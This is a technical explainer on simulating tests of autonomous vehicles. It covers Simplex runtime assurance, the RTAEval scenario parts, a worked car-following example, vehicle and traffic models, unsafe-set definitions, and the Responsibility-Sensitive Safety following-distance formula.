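# Simulation scenarios for testing safety-critical autonomous vehicles: unsafe sets, controllers and time horizons

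## What a test scenario consists of

Software called a controller drives a self-driving car or flies a pilotless aircraft. It reads the vehicle's state and returns a command such as "accelerate at 2 m/s²". The state is the set of numbers that describe the vehicle and its surroundings at one moment, mainly positions and speeds. Each command changes the state, and the controller reads the new state and issues another command, many times a second. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop. A simulation runs the same loop with a mathematical model in place of the vehicle, so a crash does no real damage. Where a failure could kill people, engineers often put two controllers in the loop, an experimental one that they want to use and a simpler, safe one that takes over when there is danger. A test of such a pair has several parts, and changing any of them can change the result.

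Simulation usually comes early in a longer series of tests. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) tests a two-controller design on bare equations of motion, then in a more realistic robot simulator, then on a real platform. UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) requires manufacturers to combine virtual tests with track and road tests. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

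Nobody can yet show that the experimental controller is safe, though it may well perform better than the safe one. Many such controllers are produced by machine learning, in which a training program adjusts a neural network until it performs well, and no engineer writes down the rule the network follows. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) observed in *RTAEval* that controllers trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) can do better in simulations and controlled environments, but that existing methods could not assure their safety in the real world.

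Learned driving components remain hard to verify. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) calls them inherently unverifiable and cites an experiment in which changing a single pixel drastically altered a network's output. It adds that formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program behaves correctly on every permitted input, does not scale to the large networks in modern driving software. "Inherently" may be too strong, since the problem is partly the amount of computation required. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) identifies specification as a second obstacle, because a proof needs an exact statement of correct behaviour, which is very hard to write for an open-ended task like making sense of a street. Driving alone is not sufficient either. After more than 200 million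 driverless miles, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) still describes finding every rare case on the road as impossible.

### From Simplex to runtime assurance

The two-controller design is about thirty years old and was first meant for safely upgrading feedback control and radar systems while they were running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) argued for its use in industry, where factories kept outdated software because a faulty upgrade could stop production. The standard protection at the time, running copies of a program on several computers and acting on the majority's output, did not help with upgrades. If engineers improved only a minority of the copies, the vote cancelled the improvement, and if they changed the majority, a bug in the new version would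 make the system fail.

The Simplex architecture lets a new controller run while a trusted one monitors it, and evaluates the new controller by how the physical system behaves. In one demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum (a rod standing upright on a moving cart) while audience members were invited to rewrite the control software, even with bugs. The new code could improve the balancing but not degrade it. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, later addressed the control questions that arise when engineers use the architecture, and applied it to a chip-making process. Later papers on the subject commonly cite this one.

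Lui Sha argued for the design more generally in his 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Foo's slides on the article, also titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, lay out its calculation about budgets. Suppose a program's reliability is e^(−kCt/E), where C is its complexity, t the running time, E the development effort and k a constant. Cutting the effort to a third triples the exponent, which cubes the reliability. So if one team with the whole budget produces a program that works with probability 0.90, three teams with a third of the budget each produce programs that work with probability 0.73. A majority vote among those three programs is right with probability 0.82, even on the generous assumption that their faults are independent. Sha concluded that diversity by itself adds little reliability, and that the gain comes from having a core simple enough to be reliable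 handle the critical functions while a more complex system does the rest.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains how a simple program can protect a system against a complicated one that nobody understands. Sha starts with the example of sorting a list. A fast but unverified program sorts the list, and a small verified routine checks that the output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, a slow, verified program supplies the answer. Driving commands can't be checked this way, because a command such as "accelerate at 4 m/s²" is neither right nor wrong in itself. Sha instead checks the state that the command would lead to. The system accepts the command, however odd it looks, if the safe controller could still keep the system safe from that state, and rejects it otherwise. Sha saw the same principle in the Boeing 777, which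 has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one derived from the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilise.

Runtime assurance lets an untrusted controller operate while a monitor can hand control to a safe one or correct its commands. Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, treat Simplex as one instance of it and say that it depends on a trustworthy safe controller and a monitor that detects trouble early enough for that controller to correct it. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, gives an example of why early detection matters. A car 3 m from a wall and heading for it at 3 m/s has not yet hit anything, but one second later it has. The monitor must therefore hand over control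 while the vehicle is still in the recoverable set, the states from which the safe controller keeps it safe from then on.

Some commercial vehicles now use versions of the idea. NVIDIA's software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs a learned driving system in parallel with a "classical" safety system, which is close to the original pattern. Waymo uses a separate onboard layer to check every trajectory its driving software generates against physical limits and traffic law. That layer is partly built with machine learning, so it departs from Sha's premise that the protecting component should be simple enough to verify.

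### The parts of a scenario

The component that makes the choice between the controllers is the decision module, and researchers have produced a great many designs for it. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, counted more than 200 papers on runtime assurance since 2020. What the field lacked was a common way to compare the designs, and the same group built RTAEval, a set of Python tools, to supply one. Its basic unit is the scenario, which consists of

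- an agent, meaning the simulated vehicle under test, with a state and a rule that gives its next state;
- one or more unsafe sets, the states that the agent must never enter;
- an untrusted controller and a safe controller;
- initial conditions, which fix everything at time zero;
- a time horizon, the simulated time at which the run stops.

The list deliberately excludes the decision module. Users plug it in separately so that they can test two competing modules on exactly the same scenario and attribute any difference in the results to the modules.

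People who test cars on roads often use "scenario" more narrowly, to mean only the traffic situation. Waymo's example of a rare scenario is a vehicle that suddenly cuts across three lanes of a freeway. In RTAEval's terms, this specifies another road user's behaviour and perhaps some initial conditions, but neither of the test vehicle's controllers. Two companies can therefore both report that they passed "the cut-in scenario" when one used a backup controller that brakes hard and the other used one that steers away, so their results are evidence about different systems.

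### A car-following example

One car following another along a straight lane is about the simplest case that has all the parts of a test scenario. The leader drives at a constant 20 m/s (72 km/h). The gap is the free distance between the two cars.

| Part of the scenario | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Agent | A test car that can accelerate or brake at 4 m/s²; one simulation step lasts 0.1 s |
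| Unsafe set | All states with a gap of 5 m or less |
| Untrusted controller | Full acceleration when the gap exceeds 10 m, otherwise full braking |
| Safe controller | Full braking until the test car's speed matches the leader's, then constant speed |
| Initial conditions | Starting gap and speed, which vary from test to test |
| Time horizon | Varies from test to test |

This example is adapted from the adaptive cruise control example that Miller and colleagues use to introduce RTAEval. The untrusted controller is theirs, as are the 10 m following distance and the 0.1 s step in their sample code. The controller uses no machine learning, but it stands in for any controller that nobody has shown to be safe. Its obvious weakness is that it accounts for the gap but not for how fast the gap is shrinking.

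RTAEval uses a proportional safe controller instead of full braking. Its command is k₁ times the error in position plus k₂ times the error in speed, where k₁ and k₂ are positive constants that the designer picks. With a gap of 12 m and a test car doing 24 m/s, the car is 2 m further back than it should be and 4 m/s too fast, so the command is 2k₁ − 4k₂. If k₁ is 1 and k₂ is 0.4, the controller accelerates the car towards the leader. If both are 1, it brakes at 2 m/s². Full braking doesn't depend on these constants and makes the arithmetic easy to do by hand.

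Take that same state, a gap of 12 m and a speed of 24 m/s, and follow it through one step of the simulation. The program first collects the state of the test car and the current position of the unsafe set, which moves along with the leader. Both controllers receive this information. The untrusted one returns +4 m/s², because 12 m is more than 10 m, and the safe one returns −4 m/s², because the test car is faster than the leader. The decision module looks at both commands and passes one of them on. Then the agent's update rule produces the next state. In RTAEval's sample code the position advances at the old speed and the speed changes afterwards, which for this example gives

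next gap = gap + (20 − speed) × 0.1

next speed = speed + acceleration × 0.1

The new gap is 11.6 m with either controller, but the new speed is 24.4 m/s under the untrusted controller and 23.6 m/s under the safe one. The gaps differ only one step later, when they are 11.16 m and 11.24 m respectively. Because commands affect the gap after a delay, a decision module that waited for the gap itself to look dangerous would tend to act too late. Finally, the program records what happened and starts the next step.

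In RTAEval's code, the decision module returns the name of a controller, and only that controller computes a command. In this example, the outcome is the same as if both controllers had run, because both depend only on the present state. A controller with memory, such as one that adds up past errors, would be missing data for every step in which it did not run.

Repeating the step until the time horizon produces an execution, which is a sequence of time-stamped simulation states. Each simulation state consists of the agent's state, the unsafe set and the command. Miller and colleagues split the execution into three traces. The agent state trace contains only the vehicle's states, the mode trace only the commands, and the unsafe set state trace only the successive definitions of the unsafe set. Their mathematical paper uses a simpler version called a run, in which states and choices of controller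 alternate (p₀, a₀, p₁, a₁ and so on) and each state follows from the previous state and choice of controller. A run is unsafe if any of its states lies in the unsafe set.

Here is part of an execution that starts from the state above. The untrusted controller operates throughout, and there is no decision module. Positions are measured from where the front of the test car starts.

| Time (s) | Test car position (m) | Test car speed (m/s) | Unsafe from (m) | Gap (m) | Command (m/s²) |
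|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.00 | 24.0 | 7 | 12.00 | +4 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 | 24.4 | 9 | 11.60 | +4 |
| 0.2 | 4.84 | 24.8 | 11 | 11.16 | +4 |
| 0.3 | 7.32 | 25.2 | 13 | 10.68 | +4 |
| 0.4 | 9.84 | 25.6 | 15 | 10.16 | +4 |
| 0.5 | 12.40 | 26.0 | 17 | 9.60 | −4 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| 1.7 | 40.96 | 21.2 | 41 | 5.04 | −4 |
| 1.8 | 43.08 | 20.8 | 43 | 4.92 | −4 |

The controller starts to brake at 0.5 s, when the test car is already closing on the leader at 6 m/s, and at 1.8 s the car is in the unsafe set. A real car would have crossed the 5 m line between the times in the last two rows, but an execution records the motion only at fixed intervals.

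RTAEval lets users look up the state at any point in a trace to find where a run went wrong. This run went wrong in the first half second, well before the gap looked alarming. If the safe controller had been in charge from the start, the gap would never have fallen below 9.8 m. But the verdict on the untrusted controller also depends on the initial conditions. If the test car starts at 23 m/s instead of 24 and nothing else changes, the untrusted controller completes the same manoeuvre without help, with a smallest gap of 5.68 m.

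## Modelling the vehicle, its sensors and other road users

The car-following example assumes that the brakes deliver 4 m/s² as soon as the safe controller commands it, on any road surface, and that every measurement is exact. In a real car, the brakes take time to respond, braking depends on the road surface, and measurements contain errors. The agent model and the models of the sensors and surrounding traffic determine how much of this difference a test can reveal.

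### The vehicle as a step function

In RTAEval, a function called step computes the agent's next state. For the car-following example, it contains the two update equations from the previous section, with the test car's position in place of the gap. Engineers call this model a double integrator because summing acceleration over time gives speed and summing speed gives position. Miller and colleagues also put both controllers inside step, so a tester who edits it to add a slippery road should check that the edit hasn't changed a controller.

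The double integrator's omissions matter most when a handover comes late. Suppose that in the run tabulated earlier, which ended in the unsafe set, the safe controller takes over after 0.4 s, when the gap is 10.16 m and the speed is 25.6 m/s. This is the last step at which a handover can still keep the vehicle out of the unsafe set. The table below shows what happens when one thing about the model changes and the handover stays at 0.4 s.

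| Change to the model | Smallest gap (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.96 | Safe |
| Brakes respond after 0.2 s; speed stays constant until then | 4.84 | Unsafe |
| Friction coefficient of 0.3, roughly packed snow | 4.55 | Unsafe |
| True gap 1 m shorter than the measured gap | 4.96 | Unsafe |

The friction coefficient is the largest force a tire can transmit divided by the load on it. Multiplying it by gravity (9.81 m/s²) gives the maximum braking deceleration, which is only 2.94 m/s² when the coefficient is 0.3.

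### From the Dubins vehicle to tire forces

A double integrator moves along a line, so it can't test a backup controller that steers. The Dubins vehicle adds a second coordinate and a heading θ:

next x = x + v cos θ × Δt

next y = y + v sin θ × Δt

next θ = θ + ω × Δt

Here v is the speed, Δt the time step and ω the commanded turn rate, up to some limit. The classic version has a constant speed, but RTAEval's controllers also change the vehicle's speed, and a three-dimensional version is used for aircraft. The model omits everything between the command and the turn. A real aircraft has to roll before it turns, so a Dubins model can make a late avoidance turn look successful. A worse problem arises in RTAEval's ground-collision scenario, where the safe controller slows the aircraft and pitches it up. This can stall a real aircraft, but the Dubins model does not include lift or stall, so a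 pass is weak evidence about recovery at low speed.

The kinematic bicycle model of a car merges the two wheels of each axle into one and sets the turn rate to ω = v tan δ / L, where v is the speed, δ the steering angle and L the distance between the axles. A limit on δ gives the car a smallest turning circle, and a stationary car can't rotate. The model assumes that the wheels roll exactly where they point, which is nearly true at walking pace. At 24 m/s, with axles 2.8 m apart, a steering angle of 0.1 radians (under 6°) implies a sideways acceleration of 20.6 m/s², but tires with a friction coefficient of 0.9 can supply only about 8.8 m/s². A backup controller that swerves around the leader could therefore pass a test on this model and slide off the road in reality. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for driving software, still uses the model to move the test car.

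The dynamic bicycle replaces the assumption about rolling with forces. The version that Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DynLimit*, use has eight states besides position and heading: forward speed, sideways speed, the rate at which the body rotates, the spin of each of four wheels (the name "bicycle" is a leftover) and the actual steering angle. At each step the model works out the lengthwise force F⁰ₓ and the sideways force F⁰ᵧ that a tire would produce if each acted alone. It then scales both down if together they exceed the available grip:

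(Fₓ, Fᵧ) = (F⁰ₓ, F⁰ᵧ) / max(1, √(F⁰ₓ² + F⁰ᵧ²) / (μF_z))

where μ is the friction coefficient and F_z the load on the tire. If braking and cornering would each take 80% of the grip, the total comes to 113%, and the model cuts each to 71%. A braking distance measured on a straight road is therefore too short for a car that is also swerving. The steering has limits as well. It turns at no more than 0.8 radians per second, so an angle of 0.1 radians takes at least an eighth of a second, in which a car at 24 m/s travels 3 m.

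Some failures can't occur in the simpler models. One *DynLimit* task has the car stop before a line on a road with less grip on one side than on the other. Unequal braking forces tend to rotate a car, and in 4 of the 45 runs it left the road. The model used for this task, however, has a state for the steering actuator but none for the brakes, so a tester would have to add the brake delay from the table above. Xiao and colleagues also did not calibrate it to any particular car, because they wanted identical physics for every controller.

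More elaborate models exist, and Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues (2026) tested how much the added detail improves accuracy in *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*. They took the control software that had driven a race car around Monza in June 2023, at up to 267 km/h, and ran it on a simulated car with 35 state variables. They then simplified the car in various ways, ran each version 30 times, and compared the largest sideways deviation from the planned path with that of the real lap. The full model was off by about 0.1 m on average. Versions with altered tires, or with each axle's wheels merged, were off by 0.3 to 0.4 m, an error of over 40%. All the models except one with reduced grip tended to predict smaller deviations than the real car's, which can make the software look safer than it is.

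Near the limit of grip, a 10% reduction in tire grip and stiffness changed the results over 18 times as much as any of the simplifications did, so modelling the suspension helps little if the tester can only guess at the road's friction. Leaving out the actuators' delay hardly affected the figure for the real lap, but the effect did not shrink in gentler driving, so Sagmeister and colleagues recommend modelling the delay anyway. Their controller was built to tolerate disturbances, and they suspect that the models would differ more with a less robust one.

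### What the controllers can measure

The simplest choice is to give the controllers the exact state, which is unrealistic but helps locate faults. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tested two planners (the part of the driving software that chooses the car's path) using the true positions of the objects in camera view. It reports success rates of 89.7% for PDM-Closed and 56.8% for Diffusion Planner. Better object detection would not prevent most of Diffusion Planner's failures.

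A tester can instead assume that each true value lies within a stated margin of its measurement. Miller and colleagues use a reachable set, which contains every state the vehicle could be in within a given time, allowing for uncertainty. They compute it from all the states that fit the measurement, and the decision module hands over control if the reachable set touches the unsafe set. In the car-following example, the tester only needs to check the shortest possible gap together with the highest possible closing speed.

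The safe controller is subject to the same errors after the handover. Suppose it takes over at the start, with a gap of 12 m and a true speed of 24 m/s, and the speedometer always reads 0.4 m/s too low. The controller stops braking at a true speed of 20.4 m/s, and the car keeps closing on the leader until it enters the unsafe set after 13 s. RTAEval's own car-following runs last 10 s, and a run of that length would end with a comfortable gap of 6.2 m.

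Random noise is easier to add, but it gives a collision rate rather than a guarantee. In highway simulations with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, *REINS* (2026) found that the collision rate of a planner called Plan-R1 rose from 12.83% to 19.87% when the noise reached 10% of each variable's normal spread. Dropping 5% of the sensor frames raised the rate from the same baseline to 16.50%. Such noise probably makes a system look safer than it is, because independent errors tend to cancel over many steps. By contrast, a van that hides a cyclist for two seconds causes the same error in forty consecutive readings, at twenty readings a second.

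To reproduce errors like that, a simulator has to generate the raw sensor data. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, renders camera images and simulates lidar (laser range scans), which the vehicle's own detection software then processes. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) used this kind of setup to isolate the effect of perception, keeping the front camera and braking controller the same and changing only the processing between them. The tests covered 155 routes with three random seeds each. Because the simulator holds the true state, the study could count both missed braking and unnecessary hard braking. However, two components trained on real images had to be left out of the simulated runs, so the tested software differed slightly from the software meant for the road.

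Rendering can also create failures. *RECAST* (2026) kept the planner and background the same and changed only how the simulator drew the other vehicles. The share of runs without a collision was 22.2% with one method and 63.0% with the other. A tester who had only the first number could easily have blamed the planner. Planners also differ in how they react to perception errors. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) found that detector errors affected the collision outcome in 24 of 1,440 recorded traffic states for PDM-Closed and in one for a simple car-following planner. That comparison looked at single decisions, without letting their consequences build up.

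### Scripted and replayed traffic

The leader in the car-following example has a fixed trajectory. Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, script other road users similarly in CARLA. For instance, one pedestrian crosses at 1.5 m/s. They run each situation 100 times with different speeds, weather and friction. Scripts are repeatable and the tester knows exactly what each run contains, but the scripted pedestrian never hesitates or jumps back.

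Recorded traffic captures real human behaviour, but replayed cars do not react to the test car, so the replay can become unrealistic when the test car departs from what the recording car did. Suppose a recorded car follows 10 m behind the test car at 24 m/s. The driver who made the recording changed lanes at this point, but the safe controller in the test brakes to 20 m/s instead. The replayed car continues at 24 m/s and hits the test car from behind about three seconds later, a collision that any attentive driver would have avoided. Replay can also make a test too easy. If a recorded driver slowed to let the recording car in, the test car gets the same gap even if it never signalled.

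Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, collected 2,636 situations in which a plausible alternative path for the test car conflicted with the recording. When they replayed the other vehicles unchanged, the test car collided with at least one of them in 83.46% of the situations. The rate in ordinary replay tests may differ, because they chose these situations for their conflicts. But a handover to a safe controller almost by definition departs from the recording, so replay is least reliable at the moment a runtime assurance test is meant to examine.

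### Traffic that reacts

Rule-based models compute each vehicle's response. The usual one is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a car's acceleration to

a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²], with s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

The car's speed is v, its desired speed is v₀, the gap to the car ahead is s and the closing speed is Δv. The desired gap s\* depends on a minimum distance s₀, a time gap T, the maximum acceleration a and a comfortable braking rate b. An IDM car behind the test car would brake when the safe controller does. But the formula accounts only for the car ahead in the same lane, so an IDM car ignores a car trying to merge from the next lane, then brakes hard once that car is in front of it. Simulated pedestrians and cyclists may not react at all. In nuPlan, a widely used driving dataset with a simulator, they follow their recorded paths because, according to *Towards learning-based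 planning* (2024), they are often uncooperative and hard to model.

Learned traffic models imitate recorded drivers. One of them, SMART, divides motion into a vocabulary of short movements and predicts the next one, as a language model predicts the next word. In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) built SMART into nuPlan to test whether the traffic model changes how a planner is evaluated. They ran 14 planners through 1,090 situations of 15 s each, once with IDM traffic and once with SMART. They took scores for replayed traffic from earlier papers. The score, from 0 to 100, combines progress, comfort and time to collision, and drops to zero if the test car causes a collision or leaves the drivable area.

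The choice of traffic model changes how planners compare. With replayed traffic, a learned planner called PlanTF scored 85 and a simple IDM planner scored 76. Both scored 77 with IDM traffic, but with SMART traffic PlanTF scored 72 to the IDM planner's 77. In ten lane changes in dense traffic, two other learned planners fell from 61 with IDM traffic to zero with SMART traffic.

Peng and colleagues, however, found that learned traffic was easier than IDM traffic for some of the same planners. They replaced IDM with a different learned model, based on diffusion (the technique behind many image generators). Both groups used a set of especially hard nuPlan situations, and their scores with IDM traffic agree to within about two points, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

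| What drives the test car | IDM traffic, Hagedorn and colleagues | SMART traffic | IDM traffic, Peng and colleagues | Diffusion traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (hand-written rules) | 76 | 74 | 75 | 67 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 68 | 63 | 69 | 76 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 59 | 58 | 60 | 73 |
| Recorded human path | 69 | 64 | 69 | 86 |

PDM-Closed beats Diffusion Planner by 11 points in SMART traffic and loses by 9 in diffusion traffic. Each group has evidence that its traffic resembles real driving more closely than IDM does, but this evidence doesn't show which of the two is closer. The last row hints at the cause of the reversal, because a recorded path can't respond to anything and its score therefore depends partly on how far the simulated traffic strays from the recording. The diffusion model moves only the vehicles that interact most with the test car and leaves the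 others on their recorded tracks, which may explain part of the difference.

Resemblance to recordings is an imperfect guide to how a traffic model will behave in a test. When SMART controlled every vehicle, including the test car, Zhang and colleagues found that an average of 0.0125 vehicles per situation caused a collision with the test car. When the test car followed its own path, the average was 0.1419, over eleven times as high. A learned traffic model can therefore produce collisions that are not the test car's fault, and a tester has to check for them.

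### Choosing the simulator and the level of detail

The execution engine is the program that runs all these models. RTAEval has a simple one in Python and can also take its data from CARLA or from AirSim, a simulator for drones and cars. Some engines, such as the one in nuPlan, update positions and speeds directly and are fast enough for thousands of runs. Engines that render sensor data are much slower, and their results may vary between identical runs. Sagmeister and colleagues repeated one simulation 30 times without sensor noise and still got varying results, partly because the software components ran in parallel with slightly different timing. Some newer simulators are neural networks that generate video of the road. Several of those evaluated in *VehDyn* (2026) reproduced sideways motion well but braking less well, so they are a poor choice for testing a safe controller that only brakes.

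If the simulator moves the car with the same step function that the decision module uses for its predictions, and the measurements are exact, the module's predictions of the car's motion are correct by construction. The test then can't show what happens when they are wrong, so the simulator should use a more detailed model than the decision module does.

The model must include every effect that can determine whether the safe controller succeeds, so the detail it needs depends on that controller. A practical way to find these effects is to take the latest handover that still works, add one effect at a time at the pessimistic end of its range, and keep those that reverse the result or use up much of the margin. Effects should also be tested in combination, since two that are harmless separately may be harmful together. In the car-following example, the model needs brake delay, road friction,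 errors in gap and speed, and a following car that reacts. It can omit sideways tire forces as long as the safe controller only brakes on a straight road with even grip. If the designer replaces that controller with one that swerves, the model needs those forces, and every test passed on the simpler model needs repeating.

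## Defining the unsafe states

In the car-following example, the unsafe set is defined by a single inequality, a gap of 5 m or less. Describing the unsafe states on a real street takes many such conditions. The tester has to decide where each boundary lies and what besides a collision counts as a failure, because a test can detect only the failures that its unsafe sets describe.

### Shapes and sizes

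Miller and colleagues built four kinds of unsafe set into RTAEval. A point is a single position. A ball contains everything within a given distance of a centre. A hyperrectangle is a box with a lower and an upper limit on each coordinate. A polytope is a region with flat faces, and the tester defines it by writing one linear inequality per face. In the toolkit's own scenarios, a ball surrounds the leading vehicle, a rectangle represents a building and a polytope represents the ground. A point needs a margin around it to be useful, because a simulated car that moves in steps will almost never land exactly on it.

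A building's set keeps the same definition throughout a run. For a moving road user, a function recomputes the definition at every step from that road user's current position. In the car-following example, the leader's rear bumper starts 12 m ahead of the test car's front bumper and moves at 20 m/s. If p is the position of the test car's front, v its speed and t the time, the unsafe set is

O = {(p, v, t) : (12 + 20t) − p ≤ 5}

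or, rearranged, all states with p ≥ 7 + 20t. Speed is part of the state but not of the condition, so the set treats a car doing 20 m/s and one doing 40 m/s at the same spot alike.

Miller and colleagues define their version with the absolute distance, |p_L(t) − p| ≤ c, where p_L is the leader's position and c is the collision distance. Taken literally, a car that drove through the leader and came out more than c ahead of it would count as safe again. Their sample decision module avoids this problem by checking only whether the car is past the near edge of the ball.

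The gap in the example runs from bumper to bumper, so it already accounts for the length of both cars. Many simulators, however, store only one reference point per vehicle, so the tester has to account for the vehicles' dimensions. The standard method is to enlarge the obstacle by the shape of the test vehicle and treat the test vehicle as a point. The enlarged shape is called a Minkowski sum. For two circles, it is a circle whose radius is the sum of the two radii.

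Circles are convenient but fit cars badly. Covering a car 4.8 m long and 1.9 m wide takes a circle with a radius of 2.58 m, so two such cars would count as colliding whenever their centres were less than 5.16 m apart. Cars side by side in lanes 3.5 m wide would always count as colliding, despite the 1.6 m gap between them. Covering each car with a row of three smaller circles (radius 1.24 m) or a box that turns with the car avoids these false collisions.

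### Moving obstacles

A decision module that predicts where the test car will be has to compare each predicted position with the unsafe set at that same moment. Suppose the test car follows 12 m behind the leader and both drive at 20 m/s. The unsafe set now begins 7 m ahead of the test car, which will cover that distance in 0.35 s, but by then the boundary will also have moved 7 m. A module that looked one second ahead and compared future positions with the present unsafe set would reject every gap under 25 m, even though the gap isn't changing.

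The same mistake can also hide a danger. If a van is 30 m from a junction at 15 m/s and the test car is 40 m from the same junction at 20 m/s, both will arrive in two seconds. A check against the van's present position misses this conflict because the junction is empty now.

*Predictive Semantic Safety* (Kim, Fradi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a four-legged robot among objects that were about to move, such as a loose ceiling fixture above a clear stretch of floor. A safety filter that used only the current positions of obstacles kept the robot safe in 43.3% of episodes. Checking the backup manoeuvre against the obstacles' predicted positions at each moment of the manoeuvre raised this to 99.3%. The scenes were built around hazards that the current layout doesn't reveal, so the difference would probably be smaller in ordinary traffic.

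Kim and colleagues enlarge the obstacle to account for uncertainty in the predictions. They start with the distance between the centres of the robot and the object, then subtract both radii, the spread of the possible outcomes, an allowance for prediction error and a required clearance. If the result is negative, the robot is too close. A tester who adopts this method should apply the allowances only to the unsafe set that the decision module uses. The simulator has every object's true position, so the set used to score the run should be based on those positions. Otherwise the standard for failure would vary with the quality of the module's predictions.

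Time steps cause a smaller problem. If the simulator treats a car as a point, the car can cross a stop line between two steps, so that no recorded state lies on the line.

### When the leader may brake

A limit of 5 m can work in the car-following example because the leader never slows down. Suppose instead that the leader brakes at 8 m/s² while the test car is travelling at 20 m/s and following 10 m behind, the distance the untrusted controller aims for. Even if the test car brakes at 4 m/s² from the same instant, it hits the leader after 2.2 s at a relative speed of 8.9 m/s. The test car was well outside the unsafe set at the start of this run, but it already could not stop in time.

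The distance a car needs therefore depends on both speeds and on how hard each car can brake. The best-known formula for it comes from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, who worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns common-sense rules such as "do not hit someone from behind" into mathematics. The minimum following distance is

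d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

or zero if this comes out negative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| v_f | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Reaction time of the rear car | 1 s |
| a | Highest acceleration of the rear car while it reacts | 2 m/s² |
| b_r | Braking that the rear car is sure to achieve afterwards | 4 m/s² |
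| b_f | Hardest braking expected of the front car | 8 m/s² |

During the reaction time, the rear car travels 20 + 1 = 21 m and speeds up to 22 m/s. It then travels another 22²/8 = 60.5 m while braking to a stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 m. The minimum distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m, over eleven times the 5 m in the car-following example.

These parameter values are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, cites the same values except for a reaction time of 0.3 s, which gives 34.1 m. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses a reaction time of 0.6 s, an acceleration of 5 m/s² and braking of 6 and 8 m/s², which gives 32.0 m. The 6 m/s² value was chosen so that the formula would roughly match a German rule of thumb that the safe distance in metres is half the speedometer reading in km/h,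 or 36 m at 72 km/h.

The proof that the distance is sufficient assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates as hard as it can until it reacts and the front car brakes as hard as it can throughout. Once the two speeds are equal, the gap keeps shrinking until both cars have stopped, because the rear car has the weaker brakes. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula makes it positive at both. For two cars that approach each other in one lane, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add the two stopping distances. With the values above and both cars braking at 4 m/s², the result is 163 m.

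A car that gets closer than the minimum distance hasn't yet failed, but RSS requires it to make a "proper response" by braking at b_r or harder, starting within the reaction time, for as long as the distance is too short. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) fits this into the Simplex architecture. The safe controller carries out the proper response, and the decision module hands over control when the distance becomes too short and returns it once there is distance to spare. The formula therefore defines a recoverable set, and the unsafe set is still the collision or a small buffer around it. If a tester set the boundary of the unsafe set at 56.5 m, a driver who cut in 40 m ahead would cause a recorded failure even if the test car responded exactly as the rule requires.

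### Objections to the rule

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) found that the formula can miss a collision during braking if the rear car has the better brakes. The work had funding from Intel, Mobileye's parent company at the time. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², the front car is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², and the reaction time is zero. The formula gives a safe distance of 6.25 m, the difference between the stopping distances. But the rear car gains 12.5 m on the front car before their speeds match, so it hits the front car. The original proof explicitly assumes that the rear car has the weaker brakes, so this is a limit on where the formula applies and not an error in it. The paper adds a second condition for this case, which testers should use if their test car has good brakes. *Slow Down, Move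 Over* (2023) has since formally verified the distances for same-direction and opposite-direction driving.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows the true values of the parameters on a given stretch of road. The test car has no data on the leader's brakes or tires, and its own braking may be worse than usual because of heat, water or a slope. Koopman and colleagues calculated the required distance for two cars at 25 m/s under a wide range of braking abilities. The distance ranged from 1.4 m, for a rear car with excellent brakes behind a front car with very poor ones, to 727 m, for a rear car on ice behind a front car on a good surface.

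The difference in grip between the two cars can matter more than how slippery the road is. In the 20 m/s example, if only the test car is on packed snow (friction coefficient 0.3), the minimum distance rises from 56.5 m to about 78 m. If both cars are on the snow, it falls to about 35 m, because the leader also takes longer to stop. A tester who lowers the friction everywhere can therefore make the situation easier by accident.

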